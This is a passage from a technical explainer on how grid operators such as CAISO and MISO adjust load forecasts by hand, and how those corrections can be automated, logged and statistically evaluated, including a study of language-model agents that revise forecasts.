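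Suppose a 600 MW plant fails at 18:40, but the market software still includes its output. An operator adds 600 MW to the load forecast so that the software schedules replacement generation. The metered load hasn't changed, so comparing the adjusted forecast with the meter shows a 600 MW error, even though the adjustment was exactly right.

A fairer comparison would use the metered load plus any supply that failed to arrive. Staff can judge the margin by how often the system needed more than they had prepared for. If they were aiming for the 80th percentile, that should happen on about one evening in five. If it never happens in a year, the margin is too large for that aim, even if nobody has complained.

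Both checks require knowing how much of each adjustment was made for each reason. The tariff requires CAISO and the other areas to log their adjustments. The log entries would provide this breakdown if they listed each amount with its reason, such as "600 MW, plant outage; 800 MW, margin for evening ramp", instead of only the 1,400 MW total.

### A winter with almost no adjustments

In its January 2026 presentation, CAISO calls load conformance in its markets a "ubiquitous practice". The monitor likewise says that all grid operators of this kind let staff adjust the inputs and outputs of their market models, because the models and systems are complex. This is a good defence of making adjustments, but not of adding 1,400 MW on an average evening, which other western areas don't do.

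CAISO has also tried to do without the adjustments. In late December 2025 it began a pilot to deal with their root causes, though it doesn't name those causes in its presentations. By April, CAISO had reported that adjustments in the hour-ahead run averaged 50 MW in peak hours in January and February 2026, down from 1,400 MW in the same months of 2025. Staff used them only 1.3% of the time in January and 0.5% in February.

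When staff add far more load in the 15-minute market than in the 5-minute market, the 15-minute run arranges transfers from neighbouring areas that the 5-minute run partly undoes. With the adjustments nearly gone, the transfers in the two runs matched more closely. In most 5-minute intervals, CAISO also had more spare capacity that could change its output by the next interval than it had a year earlier.

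Batteries may explain part of this. CAISO's battery fleet grew by about 2,000 MW in a year to 16,800 MW, and batteries can change their output almost instantly. A margin that made sense in 2017, when gas plants had to handle most of the evening ramp, may no longer be needed.

The pilot is weaker evidence that CAISO can manage without a margin in summer. CAISO calls the winter relatively quiet, and the pilot ended in early March, before a heat wave in the middle of that month when staff did raise the load figure in the day-ahead market. A margin also protects against rare events, so two months without a disaster show little about its value. If staff hold it for the worst evening in a hundred, there is a 55% chance that no such evening falls within the 59 days of January and February.

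CAISO's July presentation covers the new day-ahead market and has no figures on the real-time pilot, so it doesn't show whether adjustments stayed low once the weather turned hot. In June, the CAISO Department of Market Monitoring still argued that a longer real-time reserve "appears to be the only viable way" to reduce the need for such large adjustments. The pilot had just reduced them by 96% without a longer reserve, so that claim looks too strong for winter, though it could still be right for August.

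### Paying for reserve openly

Since 1 May 2026, CAISO has bought imbalance reserve in the day-ahead market, for itself and for two areas run by the utility PacifiCorp. This gives it an alternative to raising the day-ahead forecast. CAISO argues that buying flexibility through the market secures it at the lowest cost and makes it "explicitly priced".

According to Hildebrandt (2026), in *Department of Market Monitoring report*, the three areas paid about $7.9 million for upward reserve and $2.7 million for downward reserve in the first three months. Prices were below $5 per megawatt-hour in most hours. The requirements were highest during the morning and evening solar ramps, when uncertainty is usually greatest. No one could report comparable figures for a margin built into a forecast.

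Hidden additions to the day-ahead forecast fell over the same period. After the day-ahead market clears, CAISO secures more capacity if the supply it has bought is below its load forecast. Staff can raise the forecast used in that step, often by a chosen percentile of past uncertainty. According to Hildebrandt, they added an average of 835 MW in July 2025 and 125 MW in July 2026. They added nothing in May 2026. CAISO reports that in June they made additions only on the 11th and 12th, for 19 hours in total and by at most 810 MW.

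The new reserve can't fully explain the drop in these additions, because they were already minimal from October 2025 to January 2026, months before it existed. The later step still secured about 1,550 MW of upward capacity in an average hour from May to July, compared with 1,470 MW a year earlier. CAISO may therefore be holding more capacity in total than before, with more of it visible.

That step has also become more expensive. Until May, plants already under contract to be available had to offer their capacity there for nothing, and only the remaining 2% or so of the capacity was paid for. Contracted plants can now charge for it, and the average price from May to July was $6 per megawatt-hour. At that price, adding 835 MW around the clock would cost about $120,000 a day. The capacity had a cost before May too, but staff who raised the forecast were not shown a bill for it.

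Because the reserve is an explicit figure, people can argue about its size. CAISO found that the system used relatively little of it, since other plants covered most of the uncertainty. That could mean that CAISO is buying too much reserve, or only that reserves, like insurance, often go unused. The monitor wants CAISO to be ready to lower the percentile if prices turn out inefficiently high.

People can also find faults in the reserve product by checking it against its specification. For its first two months, a wrong setting let plants sell as much reserve as they could deliver in 60 minutes, instead of the intended 30. A plant able to raise its output by 5 MW a minute could therefore sell 300 MW when only 150 MW would arrive in time. CAISO corrected the setting on 3 July. When an operator adds 300 MW to a forecast and the plants that respond are too slow, the mistake is much easier to miss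 because there is no specification to compare them with.

### The shortage missing from MISO's prices

Staff can also set the load figure too low, possibly because they fear high prices. MISO's real-time software matches generation to load every five minutes, and operators can adjust the load figure with a load offset. The offset is meant to cover load or supply deviations that the software doesn't model. Milton (2025), writing for MISO's independent market monitor in *IMM Quarterly Report*, adds that operators shouldn't use it to keep the market from pricing a shortage.

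Milton says this is in effect what happened on the evening of 10 March 2025. Solar output was falling, wind and solar forecasts had been too high, and the software ran out of plants that could raise their output fast enough. Offsets that matched the real situation would have produced prices of $3,500 per megawatt-hour for 20 minutes. MISO used lower offsets, which removed the shortage from the market's calculation and cut prices by roughly $3,000 per megawatt-hour.

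Milton puts the market impact at $71 million. MISO's average load that spring was 69,100 MW, and multiplying 20 minutes of energy at that load by $3,000 per MWh gives about $69 million. The $71 million therefore seems to measure how much less the energy was worth at the lower price, rather than wasted fuel or equipment. It was largely money that sellers lost to buyers.

The lower price still does harm, because entering a smaller load doesn't make customers use less power. A price of $3,500 gives neighbouring systems a reason to send power at once, and it rewards owners of batteries and fast plants for keeping some capacity back. If these owners learn that operators will remove such prices, they have less reason to be ready next time. Operators will then need a larger margin to stay equally safe, and may add it to the forecast.

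CAISO's limiter on adjustments guards against a false shortage, whereas at MISO the monitor believes the adjustment hid a real one. Judging either case requires knowing what the load figure should have been, which is hard to establish afterwards if operators have combined a forecast, a supply correction and a concern about prices in one number.

The only account of MISO's view comes from the monitor. According to Milton, MISO agrees that the offsets it chose that evening were not ideal. MISO and the monitor are working on a calculator for choosing offsets and on better procedures, partly to ensure that operators don't base an offset on the price it will produce.

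## Automatic corrections as the alternative to hand corrections

An operator who corrects a forecast by hand has to choose how many megawatts to add or subtract. If the same kind of error recurs, software can calculate the correction instead from the difference between past forecasts and the actual load. It does this every day, whether or not anyone in the control room has noticed a problem, but it can't account for upcoming changes that aren't reflected in past data, such as a factory closing tomorrow.

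### A correction that updates every day

The simplest automatic correction is a rolling average, which adds the mean of, say, the last 30 errors to the next forecast. It gives an error from four weeks ago as much weight as yesterday's, so it reacts slowly when the bias changes.

A Kalman filter, a method from 1960s control engineering, decides after each new error how far to move the correction. For a single bias, the rule is

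g = P / (P + σ²)

new c = c + g × (e − c)

new P = (1 − g) × P + q

Here c is the current correction, e is the base forecast's latest error and σ is the standard deviation of the random error. P is the variance of the filter's estimate of the bias, which is large when the estimate is uncertain, and q is the variance of the bias's day-to-day drift. The gain g is the share of each surprise that goes into the correction.

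Suppose σ is 600 MW and q is 30,000 MW² (a drift of about 173 MW a day). The filter starts on Monday with a correction of zero and P equal to σ². The model's forecasts are about 500 MW too low all week. On Thursday, several factories close for one day and load falls by 1,400 MW.

| Day | Correction (MW) | Error of base forecast (MW) | Error after correction (MW) | Gain | Next correction (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
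| Monday | 0 | +600 | +600 | 0.50 | 300 |
| Tuesday | 300 | +400 | +100 | 0.37 | 337 |
| Wednesday | 337 | +700 | +363 | 0.31 | 450 |
| Thursday | 450 | −900 | −1,350 | 0.28 | 68 |
| Friday | 68 | +500 | +432 | 0.27 | 184 |

Through Wednesday, the filter lowers the RMSE from 580 to 409 MW. On Thursday, it adds 450 MW to a forecast that is already 900 MW too high. It then includes the error from the closure in its bias estimate, so Friday's correction is only 68 MW although the model's forecast is still too low. Over the whole week, the filter raises the RMSE from 643 to 709 MW.

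A larger q would make the filter react faster to a lasting change, but a one-day event would then do more damage. No setting avoids both problems, because a lasting change and a one-day event look the same on the first day.

The example also assumes that each day's error is available before the next forecast, which is often untrue for day-ahead forecasts. As shown earlier, an error becomes less useful as the hours pass. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026), in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models*, forecast French load and add a fraction of the latest error, with a separate fraction for each forecast horizon. This correction has most of its effect in the first few hours.

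### A second model trained on the errors

A second model can detect patterns that an average misses, such as errors that occur only on cold Monday mornings. Engineers train it on the base model's past errors and add its output to the forecast. But it may learn random error instead of real patterns.

*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition* (de Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) tested automatic corrections on load forecasts for an undisclosed location that used about 1,100 MW on average. In early 2020, before the pandemic disrupted demand, the base model had a mean absolute error of 20.7 MW. A correction from a random forest trained on the model's errors raised the error to 23.0 MW, while one from a simple regression on the last 24 available hourly errors lowered it to 19.3 MW.

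The most useful information for correcting a forecast may often be in the sequence of the model's past errors. On five standard forecasting datasets, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* found that a simple model's errors were correlated over time. But a regression that predicted those errors from a summary of the model's recent inputs did worse than predicting their average.

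### The French lockdown

France went into lockdown on 17 March 2020, and its electricity load dropped within days. The error of the additive model used by the electricity company EDF rose from its usual 1% or so to around 5% for the first few weeks, and experts had to correct the forecasts by hand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested automatic alternatives to hand correction.

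Their base model adds up separate effects, such as those of temperature, the day of the week and the previous day's load. A Kalman filter multiplies each effect by a coefficient and updates all the coefficients as new load data arrive. The filter can therefore shrink the difference between weekdays and weekends without changing the effect of cold weather, which a single correction in megawatts can't do.

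| Method | Error, Sept 2019 to 15 March 2020 | Error, 16 March to 15 April | Error, 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter given the lockdown date | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Combination with "every day is Saturday" | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The filter on its own removed only about a quarter of the error in the first month, because its settings came from calmer years and let the coefficients change only slowly. It did much better when the researchers gave it the date of the lockdown and let the coefficients change sharply that day.

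Even with the date, the filter needed some lockdown data before it could help much. Over the first two days its RMSE was 2,674 MW, compared with 3,005 MW for the base model. A model adjusted using data from Italy, which had locked down a week earlier, had a lower RMSE of 1,984 MW.

The most accurate combination in the first month included a model that forecast every day as if it were a Saturday. By itself, that model had an error of 6.09%, worse than the uncorrected model. But its forecasts were too low when the others were too high, so a weighted average came closer to the actual load.

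These automatic results therefore relied heavily on people, who supplied the date, the comparison with Italy and the idea about Saturdays, while the software calculated the megawatts. Obst and colleagues tested on past data with measured temperatures, so forecasters working at the time would have had larger errors.

### What followed

In early 2021, de Vilmarest and Goude won a competition to forecast load after the pandemic's disruption. They used a newer filter, VIKING, that also estimates how fast the coefficients should change. With it, the additive model's mean absolute error was 12.7 MW, compared with 22.7 MW for a version trained only on pre-2020 data. A weighted combination of 28 adaptive models had an error of 10.9 MW, about 1% of the load.

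The competition also allows a rare comparison between an automatic system left alone and one changed by hand. During the 30 days of scoring, de Vilmarest and Goude kept changing which models they combined and how. On 8 February, for example, they relied on a single model because it had been the best over the previous week. Their final error was 10.84 MW, but it would have been 10.51 MW if they had kept their original method. The difference is small and covers only one month, but even these experts in adaptive forecasting reacted too much to recent results, as the sales planners described earlier did.

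Later work extended the approach to other conditions. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) combined adaptive models to forecast French demand during the 2022 energy crisis. *Frugal day-ahead forecasting of multiple local electricity loads by aggregating adaptive models* (2023) forecast many local loads without building a separate model for each. *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load* (2023) found that, for regional net load in Great Britain, removing two hard-to-obtain inputs harmed an adaptive model less than a fixed one.

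An adaptive model still needs a suitable memory length. In *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, Wang, Goude and Yao (2026) avoid choosing a single length by running 16 corrections side by side. Most have nominal memories between 20 and 5,000 days, and one has unlimited memory. The system combines them with seven uncorrected forecasts and gives more weight to those that have done well.

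The system was tested on French daily load from 2019 to January 2021 without being given the lockdown dates. During the 56 days of lockdown, its RMSE was 1,086 MW, compared with 2,453 MW when it combined only the uncorrected forecasts. The improvement in the quiet period beforehand was much smaller, from 691 to 623 MW. The best single memory length was about 44 days during the lockdown and 1,000 days before it, so no fixed length would have suited both periods.

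Adding outside information could reduce errors almost as much as this adaptation. Wang and colleagues also tested TabICL, a pretrained model for tabular data, which had an RMSE of 2,944 MW during the lockdown. Adding an index of government restrictions as an input cut that to 1,133 MW. All the methods used measured temperatures. On two other datasets, where the base models made nearly the same errors, combining corrections improved accuracy by less than 0.5%.

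### Improving published forecasts with a limited downside

An outsider can correct a grid operator's forecast without seeing the model behind it if past forecasts and loads are public. European operators publish both, and the studies by Kazmi and Tao and by Möbius and colleagues, described earlier, found persistent errors that a correction could use. According to *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Girolimetto and Di Fonzo also improved the Italian operator's regional forecasts by combining them with a naive daily forecast. These errors remained after any corrections the operators' own staff had made.

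The harder problem is to remove such errors without spoiling a forecast that is already good. The September 2026 paper tackles it by combining three candidates: the published forecast, a version corrected by a small neural network that never changes after training, and a version corrected by a network that keeps updating. Each candidate has a weight, and the three weights add up to one. Once the actual load for a forecast day is available, the system updates the weights:

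new weight = old weight × exp(−0.1 × loss), rescaled so that the weights add up to one.

A candidate's loss is its squared error divided by the published forecast's average squared error in an earlier period. If two candidates start with equal weights and have daily losses of 1 and 2, the better one has 52.5% of the weight after one day and 95% after 30 days. Giving a corrected forecast 30% of the weight and the published one 70% is the same as applying 30% of the correction, so the weights act as a damping factor that updates automatically.

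Before the test begins, the system runs the same updates over about 200 earlier days, so a candidate that did badly on those days starts with little weight. The test covered seven European zones, with data ending in January 2019. The table gives the change in mean squared error from the published forecast, averaged over five runs.

| Zone | Fixed correction | Updating correction | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
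| Hungary | −41.1% | −57.5% | −57.3% |
| Germany | −25.1% | −20.5% | −25.0% |
| Italy | −9.8% | +48.2% | −10.1% |
| Portugal | −2.8% | +1.1% | −2.4% |
| Denmark | +1.0% | +84.9% | −0.5% |
| Croatia | +0.1% | +35.2% | −0.3% |
| Belgium | +0.5% | +20.6% | −0.1% |

The combination improved the forecast in every zone, though hardly at all in three of them. In Hungary the RMSE fell by about a third. In Denmark, where the published forecast was the most accurate, the system gave that forecast 64% of the weight on average and so avoided most of the harm from the updating correction. The worst of the 35 runs raised the squared error by only 0.37%. The underlying theory doesn't guarantee that increases will stay this small, because it limits only how far the total loss over a long period can exceed the best candidate's.

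Because of this caution, the combination lowered the squared error by only 13.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for the running mean of past errors described earlier. The running mean, however, made Denmark's forecast much worse. When the researchers added it to the combination as a fourth candidate, the average improvement rose to 20.9%, but Denmark's squared error increased by 5.0%. The running mean had done well for Denmark in the earlier period, so it started the test there with 60% of the weight.

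### Learning from load figures that change

European operators' early load figures differ from the settled figures by an average of 0.6% in Hungary and 9.4% in Italy. The settled figures can take three months to arrive. When the researchers trained the system on early figures but scored it against settled ones, it improved forecasts in only four of the seven zones. Italy's forecasts went from a 10.1% improvement to a 6.2% deterioration.

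A weighted average of the candidate forecasts can't correct a bias they all share. If the forecasts are 19,000, 19,200 and 19,400 MW and the settled load is 21,000 MW, every possible weighted average is at least 1,600 MW too low.

The remedy is to learn from the settled figures, even if they arrive late. With a 30-day delay, the combination improved forecasts in all seven zones, by between 6.5% in Belgium and about 50% in Italy. In Hungary, where the figures are barely revised, the delay only slowed learning, and the improvement shrank from 53% to 47%. The researchers couldn't test the full 90-day delay because the starting period would have used up 291 of the 297 days set aside for preparation.

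Hand corrections can have the same problem. A forecaster who judges the model by early load figures that are 5% too low will conclude that it forecasts too high, and may lower a forecast that was right.

### California's percentile adjustment

CAISO's additions to the day-ahead forecast, described in the previous section, combine automatic and hand correction. A regression calculates how many megawatts to add, and staff choose a percentile and the hours to cover.

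The regression estimates how far net load might rise above the day-ahead forecast by the time the 15-minute market runs. CAISO's procedure calls for the 50th percentile of this estimate when uncertainty is moderate and the 75th or 97.5th when loads or uncertainty are high. On calm days, staff can use the 25th or add nothing. CAISO's Department of Market Monitoring used the size of the 2025 adjustments to estimate which percentile staff had chosen each day.

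| Setting | Share of days | Average addition when applied (MW) | Outcomes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 52% | – | – |
| 50th percentile, about 16 hours | 19% | 1,052 | 79% |
| 50th percentile, morning and evening peaks | 13% | 1,538 | 81% |
| 75th percentile, about 16 hours | 11% | 1,558 | 89% |
| 97.5th percentile, about 16 hours | 4% | 2,732 | 98% |

The 50th-percentile setting should have covered about half of the outcomes, but it covered around 80%. When the monitor re-ran the regression, it found coverage of 74% over all hours and 79% in peak hours, and called these rates inflated. One cause is that the regression forecasts the largest of the four 15-minute increases in each hour, while the coverage check counts all four separately.

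For example, suppose the increases in one hour are 400, 600, 700 and 900 MW, and the adjustment is 800 MW. The adjustment covers three of the four increases but not the maximum. If an adjustment covers the maximum in half of all hours, and half of the increases in the remaining hours, it covers 75% of increases overall.

The label therefore misled anyone who took it literally. By the cost formula in the previous section, the 50th percentile suits an operator when a megawatt of shortage costs the same as a megawatt of surplus, while 80% coverage is right when the shortage costs four times as much. Staff could have preferred that level of caution, but they should have known they were choosing it.

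The monitor found that the regression at the 97.5th percentile rested on only four or five observations and that just 1% of its coefficients were statistically significant, so one unusual day could change the result a great deal. The largest increase in 2025 was 6,500 MW, two and a half times the year's 97.5th percentile of about 2,600 MW. In such extreme conditions, a formula's estimate may be no more reliable than an experienced operator's.

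In May 2026, the day-ahead imbalance reserve took over most of this role. It pays plants to keep capacity available and leaves the load forecast unchanged. According to Hildebrandt, gas plants supplied about 58% of the upward reserve from May to July. Wind and solar plants supplied about 75% of the downward reserve, which they can do by cutting their output.

The new reserve also replaces a daily staff decision with a fixed target. The initial target is the 90th percentile in every hour, whereas in 2025 staff made no adjustment on more than half of days. CAISO plans to consider raising the target to the 97.5th percentile, a level staff had chosen on only 4% of days. A fixed target prevents overreaction to yesterday's shortage, but it also leaves out what staff know about tomorrow, unless they go back to adjusting the forecast.

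### Language models that revise forecasts

Software could also make some of the corrections that depend on outside information. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model revises another model's forecast. The language model can look up holidays, retrieve past data and consult notes on its earlier revisions. It can then scale, shift or cap the forecast over a range of dates, or overwrite single days.

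The software records every revision with its evidence and a confidence score, and prevents the language model from changing the base forecast or the historical data. Under its instructions, the language model also must not revise a forecast that already includes the event. These safeguards address poor records and counting the same effect twice, two faults of hand correction described earlier.

The researchers, who work at the travel company Trip.com, tested the system on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. TimesFM, a pretrained forecasting model, produced the base forecast. They compared the system's results with those of Prophet, a statistical forecasting program given holiday dates. The table shows mean absolute errors in the paper's scaled units for a 126-day forecast.

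| Days | Prophet | TimesFM | TimesFM with revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Year | 240.7 | 304.4 | 28.4 |
| Spring Festival | 508.6 | 742.7 | 89.3 |
| Qingming Festival | 199.4 | 324.2 | 169.3 |
| Labour Day | 188.3 | 516.4 | 59.0 |
| All 126 days | 182.9 | 259.8 | 185.7 |

The revisions greatly reduced the errors on holidays, but over the whole period the revised forecast was no more accurate than Prophet's. Judging from the figures, the average error on the 106 ordinary days was about 205 with revisions, 204 without them and 153 for Prophet. The language model sensibly left the forecasts for ordinary days almost unchanged, but this meant it did not correct the base model's weakness on those days.

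Much of the holiday improvement came from a simple method. For Spring Festival, the language model took the previous year's sales around the same lunar holiday and adjusted them for the change in normal sales. Software that finds similar past days, like the program New England's forecasters use, might do this equally well, but Liao and colleagues didn't compare the system with such a program or with a human planner.

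Using the system's notes on past revisions had mixed results in a separate three-week test. It raised the error slightly in the second week, from 172 to 176, but lowered it from 93 to 60 in the third. Two weeks on a single route are too few to tell whether the system learns reliably.

In load forecasting, a language model could be most useful for reading news that has no standard format, such as the school closure notices that PJM struggles to collect. It could list the closed districts within minutes, and a statistical model could then estimate the effect on load. The ticket-sales tests relied on calendars and past sales, so they are weak evidence of how well this would work.

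### Combining automatic and hand corrections

Automatic correction works better than hand correction when an error lasts long enough to measure. The Hungarian forecast had such an error, and software removed much of it without anyone having to explain its cause. Software can also check hundreds of local forecasts every day, which control room staff can't. But by the time the software has measured the effect of a sudden event, the event may be over. Someone who knows about the event in advance can correct the forecast before the first error occurs.

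Hand and automatic corrections can work together if the software keeps the event's effect out of its error history. In the five-day example, if the operator knows about Thursday's closure and subtracts 1,400 MW, Thursday's error is only 50 MW. If the filter also allows for those 1,400 MW when it updates, Friday's correction is 464 MW instead of 68 MW, and Friday's error is 36 MW. The RMSE for the week falls to about 318 MW, half that of the uncorrected forecast.

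De Vilmarest and Goude made a similar adjustment during the competition. They noticed that 5 February had been unusual in each of the previous three years, and reduced their forecast for that day by up to about 3.8%. A week later, they adjusted the recorded load for 5 February, because their models used the load from seven days earlier and would otherwise have carried the unusual day's load into the forecast for 12 February.

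The operator also has to see the automatic correction before adding another, to avoid correcting the same error twice.

The hand-corrected forecast can also be one of the candidates in a weighted combination. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* notes that the candidates can come from human experts as well as models. The weights would limit the harm from an operator who often changes good forecasts. But the weights would mostly reflect ordinary days, when the operator has little to add, so the operator's forecast could get almost no weight just before a storm. It is therefore safer to apply hand corrections for confirmed events after the weighting and leave other corrections to the software.

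## How to test whether a correction helped

A control room can decide which corrections to keep making only if it knows how the earlier ones turned out. Daily error figures don't show this, because they describe only the final forecast. Staff also need the forecast they replaced, and the simplest way to keep it is a log with one entry for each correction. This entry is invented:

| Field | Entry |
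|---|---|
| Hours | 17:00 to 21:00, 14 August |
| Base forecast | 20,900, 21,000, 20,700 and 20,200 MW |
| Final forecast | 20,600, 20,700, 20,400 and 19,900 MW |
| Time and author | 11:40, forecaster C |
| Trigger | Phone call from a customer |
| Reason | Steelworks closed from 17:00, which the model's inputs don't show |
| Aim | Accuracy, −300 MW; margin, 0 MW |
| Actual load, early figures | 20,500, 20,800, 20,500 and 20,100 MW |
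| Actual load, settled figures | To follow |

The forecaster has to write down the reason for the correction and its aim before anyone knows the actual load. If one correction serves both aims, the entry should give the megawatts for each, because the two aims need different tests. When a rule makes the correction, the entry should list the rule and its version number as the author.

Recording how confident the forecaster is in each correction also helps. Liao and colleagues, who use a language model to revise forecasts of ticket sales, tell it to rate its confidence in a revision at 0.9 when two strong pieces of evidence agree, 0.7 for one strong piece, 0.5 for weak evidence and 0.3 when a user's instruction is the only basis. Control-room staff who rated their corrections the same way could later check whether the confident ones did better than the doubtful ones.

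The log should also show when each piece of information arrived. *Phorecaster 365* (Kazemzadeh and Naderi, 2026), the drug-sales design mentioned earlier, stores both the time of an event and the time the forecasting system learned of it. A school closure announced at 5 a.m. on Tuesday, the day it took effect, couldn't have improved a forecast published on Monday afternoon, so a fair test shouldn't count missing it as the forecaster's error.

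### Calculating forecast value added

Forecast value added is the base forecast's error minus the final forecast's error over the same hours, so a positive figure means the correction reduced the error. An error of 1 MW that lasts an hour is 1 MWh. In the entry above, the base forecast's absolute errors add up to 900 MWh and the final forecast's to 500 MWh, so the forecast value added is 400 MWh, even though the correction made the forecast for the last hour worse.

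A correction helped if the final forecast has a smaller error than the base forecast for the same hours. Comparing corrected hours with uncorrected ones would mislead, because load forecasters choose which forecasts to change. For example, if the base forecast was off by 4% in the corrected hours and the final forecast by 3%, the corrections helped, even if the error in the uncorrected hours was only 1.5%.

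The base forecast also has to be the latest one available when the forecaster made the correction. Suppose that at 06:00 the model forecasts a load of 20,900 MW, and at 10:00, after a hotter weather forecast, it forecasts 22,000 MW. At 10:30 a forecaster raises this to 22,200 MW, and the load turns out to be 22,000 MW. The newer weather data had already removed the whole error, so the correction added 200 MW of error. Measured against the 06:00 forecast, however, the correction would seem to have cut the error from 1,100 to 200 MW.

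### Forty corrections

Suppose a control room makes 40 corrections in a year, each on a different day. Five are large corrections for confirmed events such as factory shutdowns. The other 35 are small changes to forecasts that looked slightly wrong.

| Corrections | Number | Value added by each (MWh) | Total (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | +300 | +1,500 |
| Small | 35 | −20 | −700 |
| All | 40 | | +800 |

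Judging corrections requires both their success rate and the total change in error. Staff made the forecast worse 88% of the time but removed 800 MWh of error overall, so banning corrections because of their low success rate would lose that reduction. But a manager who looked only at the total would miss that staff would have removed 1,500 MWh without the small corrections.

The control room should keep making the large corrections and stop making the small ones. It is better to require a named fact that the model lacks than to set a minimum size, because people may enlarge their changes to meet the minimum. Requiring a fact would still allow a forecaster to subtract 50 MW for a confirmed 50 MW shutdown. It would also save time. Fildes and colleagues call the adjustment process "expensive and time consuming", and at ten minutes each, the 35 small corrections took nearly six hours.

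Splitting the log into upward and downward corrections shows whether staff lean towards high forecasts. Splitting it by horizon shows whether corrections made a day ahead do as well as those made an hour ahead, when more information is available. Results for individual forecasters are the easiest to misread, because one forecaster may work the shifts when storms arrive. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend reporting results by reason, difficulty, horizon and how cases were assigned, instead of simply ranking the reviewers.

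A log of 40 corrections is too small to split by direction, size and trigger at once. Two directions, three sizes and four triggers make 24 groups with an average of fewer than two corrections each, so some group will look very good or very bad by chance. The control room should choose one or two breakdowns before looking at the results.

Even the overall total depends on a few large events. If there had been two that year instead of five, the same staff, correcting forecasts the same way, would have added 100 MWh of error instead of removing 800 MWh.

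### Comparing staff with a simple automatic correction

A correction can beat the base forecast and still be unnecessary. Suppose the model is about 500 MW too low every evening for a month, and a forecaster notices and adds 400 MW each evening. This greatly reduces the error, but automatically adding the average of recent errors might have done as well. If the forecaster's corrections reduced total error by 800 MWh and the automatic correction would have reduced it by 600 MWh over the same hours, the forecaster's own contribution was 200 MWh.

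To be compared fairly with the forecaster, the automatic correction can use only the errors that were available at the time, and the analyst has to choose its settings in advance. Otherwise the formula benefits from information the forecaster didn't have.

A large gain may also be due more to a weak base forecast than to a good correction. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* applied the same automatic method to several kinds of base forecast. The method lowered the squared error of two simple statistical methods by 21% to 91%, but never by more than 11.5% for the trained and pretrained models. On one of the paper's standard datasets, every forecast, corrected or not, was worse than repeating the value from the previous cycle. A control room with a weak model should therefore expect staff corrections to show large gains, but should probably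 fix the model first.

### Days that people remember and days they leave alone

People tend to judge corrections by the days they remember. In the example of 40 corrections, a forecaster who remembered only the five factory shutdowns would remember only corrections that helped. The hand-picked Memorial Day and typhoon cases in *Large Language Model-Empowered Interactive Load Forecasting* can mislead in the same way. The paper proposes that the software record how users changed past forecasts and what followed, and show this to users in similar situations. This would help only if the software also showed the corrections that failed.

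Staff should also log every correction they consider but decide against, including its size. For example, a forecaster might write "considered −800 MW for school closures, not confirmed, no change". If the load then comes in 700 MW below the base forecast, the correction would have left an error of only 100 MW, so the decision added 600 MWh of error in each such hour. Without these entries, a forecaster who corrects only when certain will have an excellent record, even after missing many corrections that would have helped.

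Staff can use these entries to compare standards of evidence for making a correction. If most of the unconfirmed corrections would have helped, staff are waiting too long for confirmation. If most would have done harm, the entries are evidence for waiting that a log of completed corrections can't provide.

### A paired test with days as the unit

A gain of 800 MWh could be luck. The usual way to check is with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. It checks whether the average difference between two forecasts' errors could plausibly be zero. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* stresses that the test was meant for comparing forecasts, not the models behind them, so it suits comparing a base forecast with a final one.

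For each day, the analyst adds up the absolute errors of the base forecast and subtracts those of the final forecast. If D is the average of these daily gains and n is the number of days, the test statistic is

D / √(V / n), with V = γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + …).

Here γ₀ is the variance of the daily gains, γ₁ is the covariance between gains one day apart, γ₂ is the covariance between gains two days apart, and so on for as many days as the analyst includes. If the forecasts are equally accurate and the sample is large, the statistic falls outside the range from −2 to +2 about 5% of the time.

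The test uses one figure per day because the hours of a day are not independent evidence. A day-ahead forecaster predicts all 24 hours at once from the same information, as *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) points out, so *Day-ahead electricity price forecasting with high-dimensional structures* (2018) calculates a single statistic from each day's 24 errors. The same reasoning applies to load forecasts.

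Suppose corrections over 100 days gain an average of 150 MWh a day, with a standard deviation of 900 MWh. If the days are independent, the test statistic is 1.67, which is weak evidence that the corrections helped. If the gain is the same in every hour of a day but the analyst treats all 2,400 hours as independent, the statistic rises to 8.2 and greatly overstates the evidence.

Gains on neighbouring days can be correlated too, especially in a heat wave. *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) explains that positive correlation between successive gains raises V and so lowers the statistic. With a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, fading steadily after that, the statistic falls from 1.67 to about 1.22. The paper also notes that the test covers only the average gain, not its risk, so the analyst should report the worst days as well.

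The 40 corrections have an average gain of 20 MWh and a standard deviation of 107 MWh, so the test statistic is only 1.18, even assuming the days are independent. Including the 325 days without a correction, each with a gain of zero, leaves it at 1.18. Almost all of the gain comes from five days, so a longer test period helps only if it contains more large events.

V is hard to estimate from a short record. Shin and Schor (2026) simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts in *ForeComp*, a software package for these tests. With 75 cases and forecasts 12 steps ahead, the original version of the test wrongly found a difference 16% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Versions that allow for the uncertainty in V stayed close to 5%.

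One of these safer versions needs no estimate of V. The analyst divides the record into, say, ten blocks of consecutive days, averages the gains in each block and applies an ordinary t-test to the ten averages. With 1,000 cases and forecasts one step ahead, the test detected a real difference 71% of the time with ten blocks but only 19% of the time with two. With 75 cases, none of the tests detected it more than 13% of the time. If a control room finds no significant gain after two or three months, that is therefore only weak evidence that the correction doesn't help.

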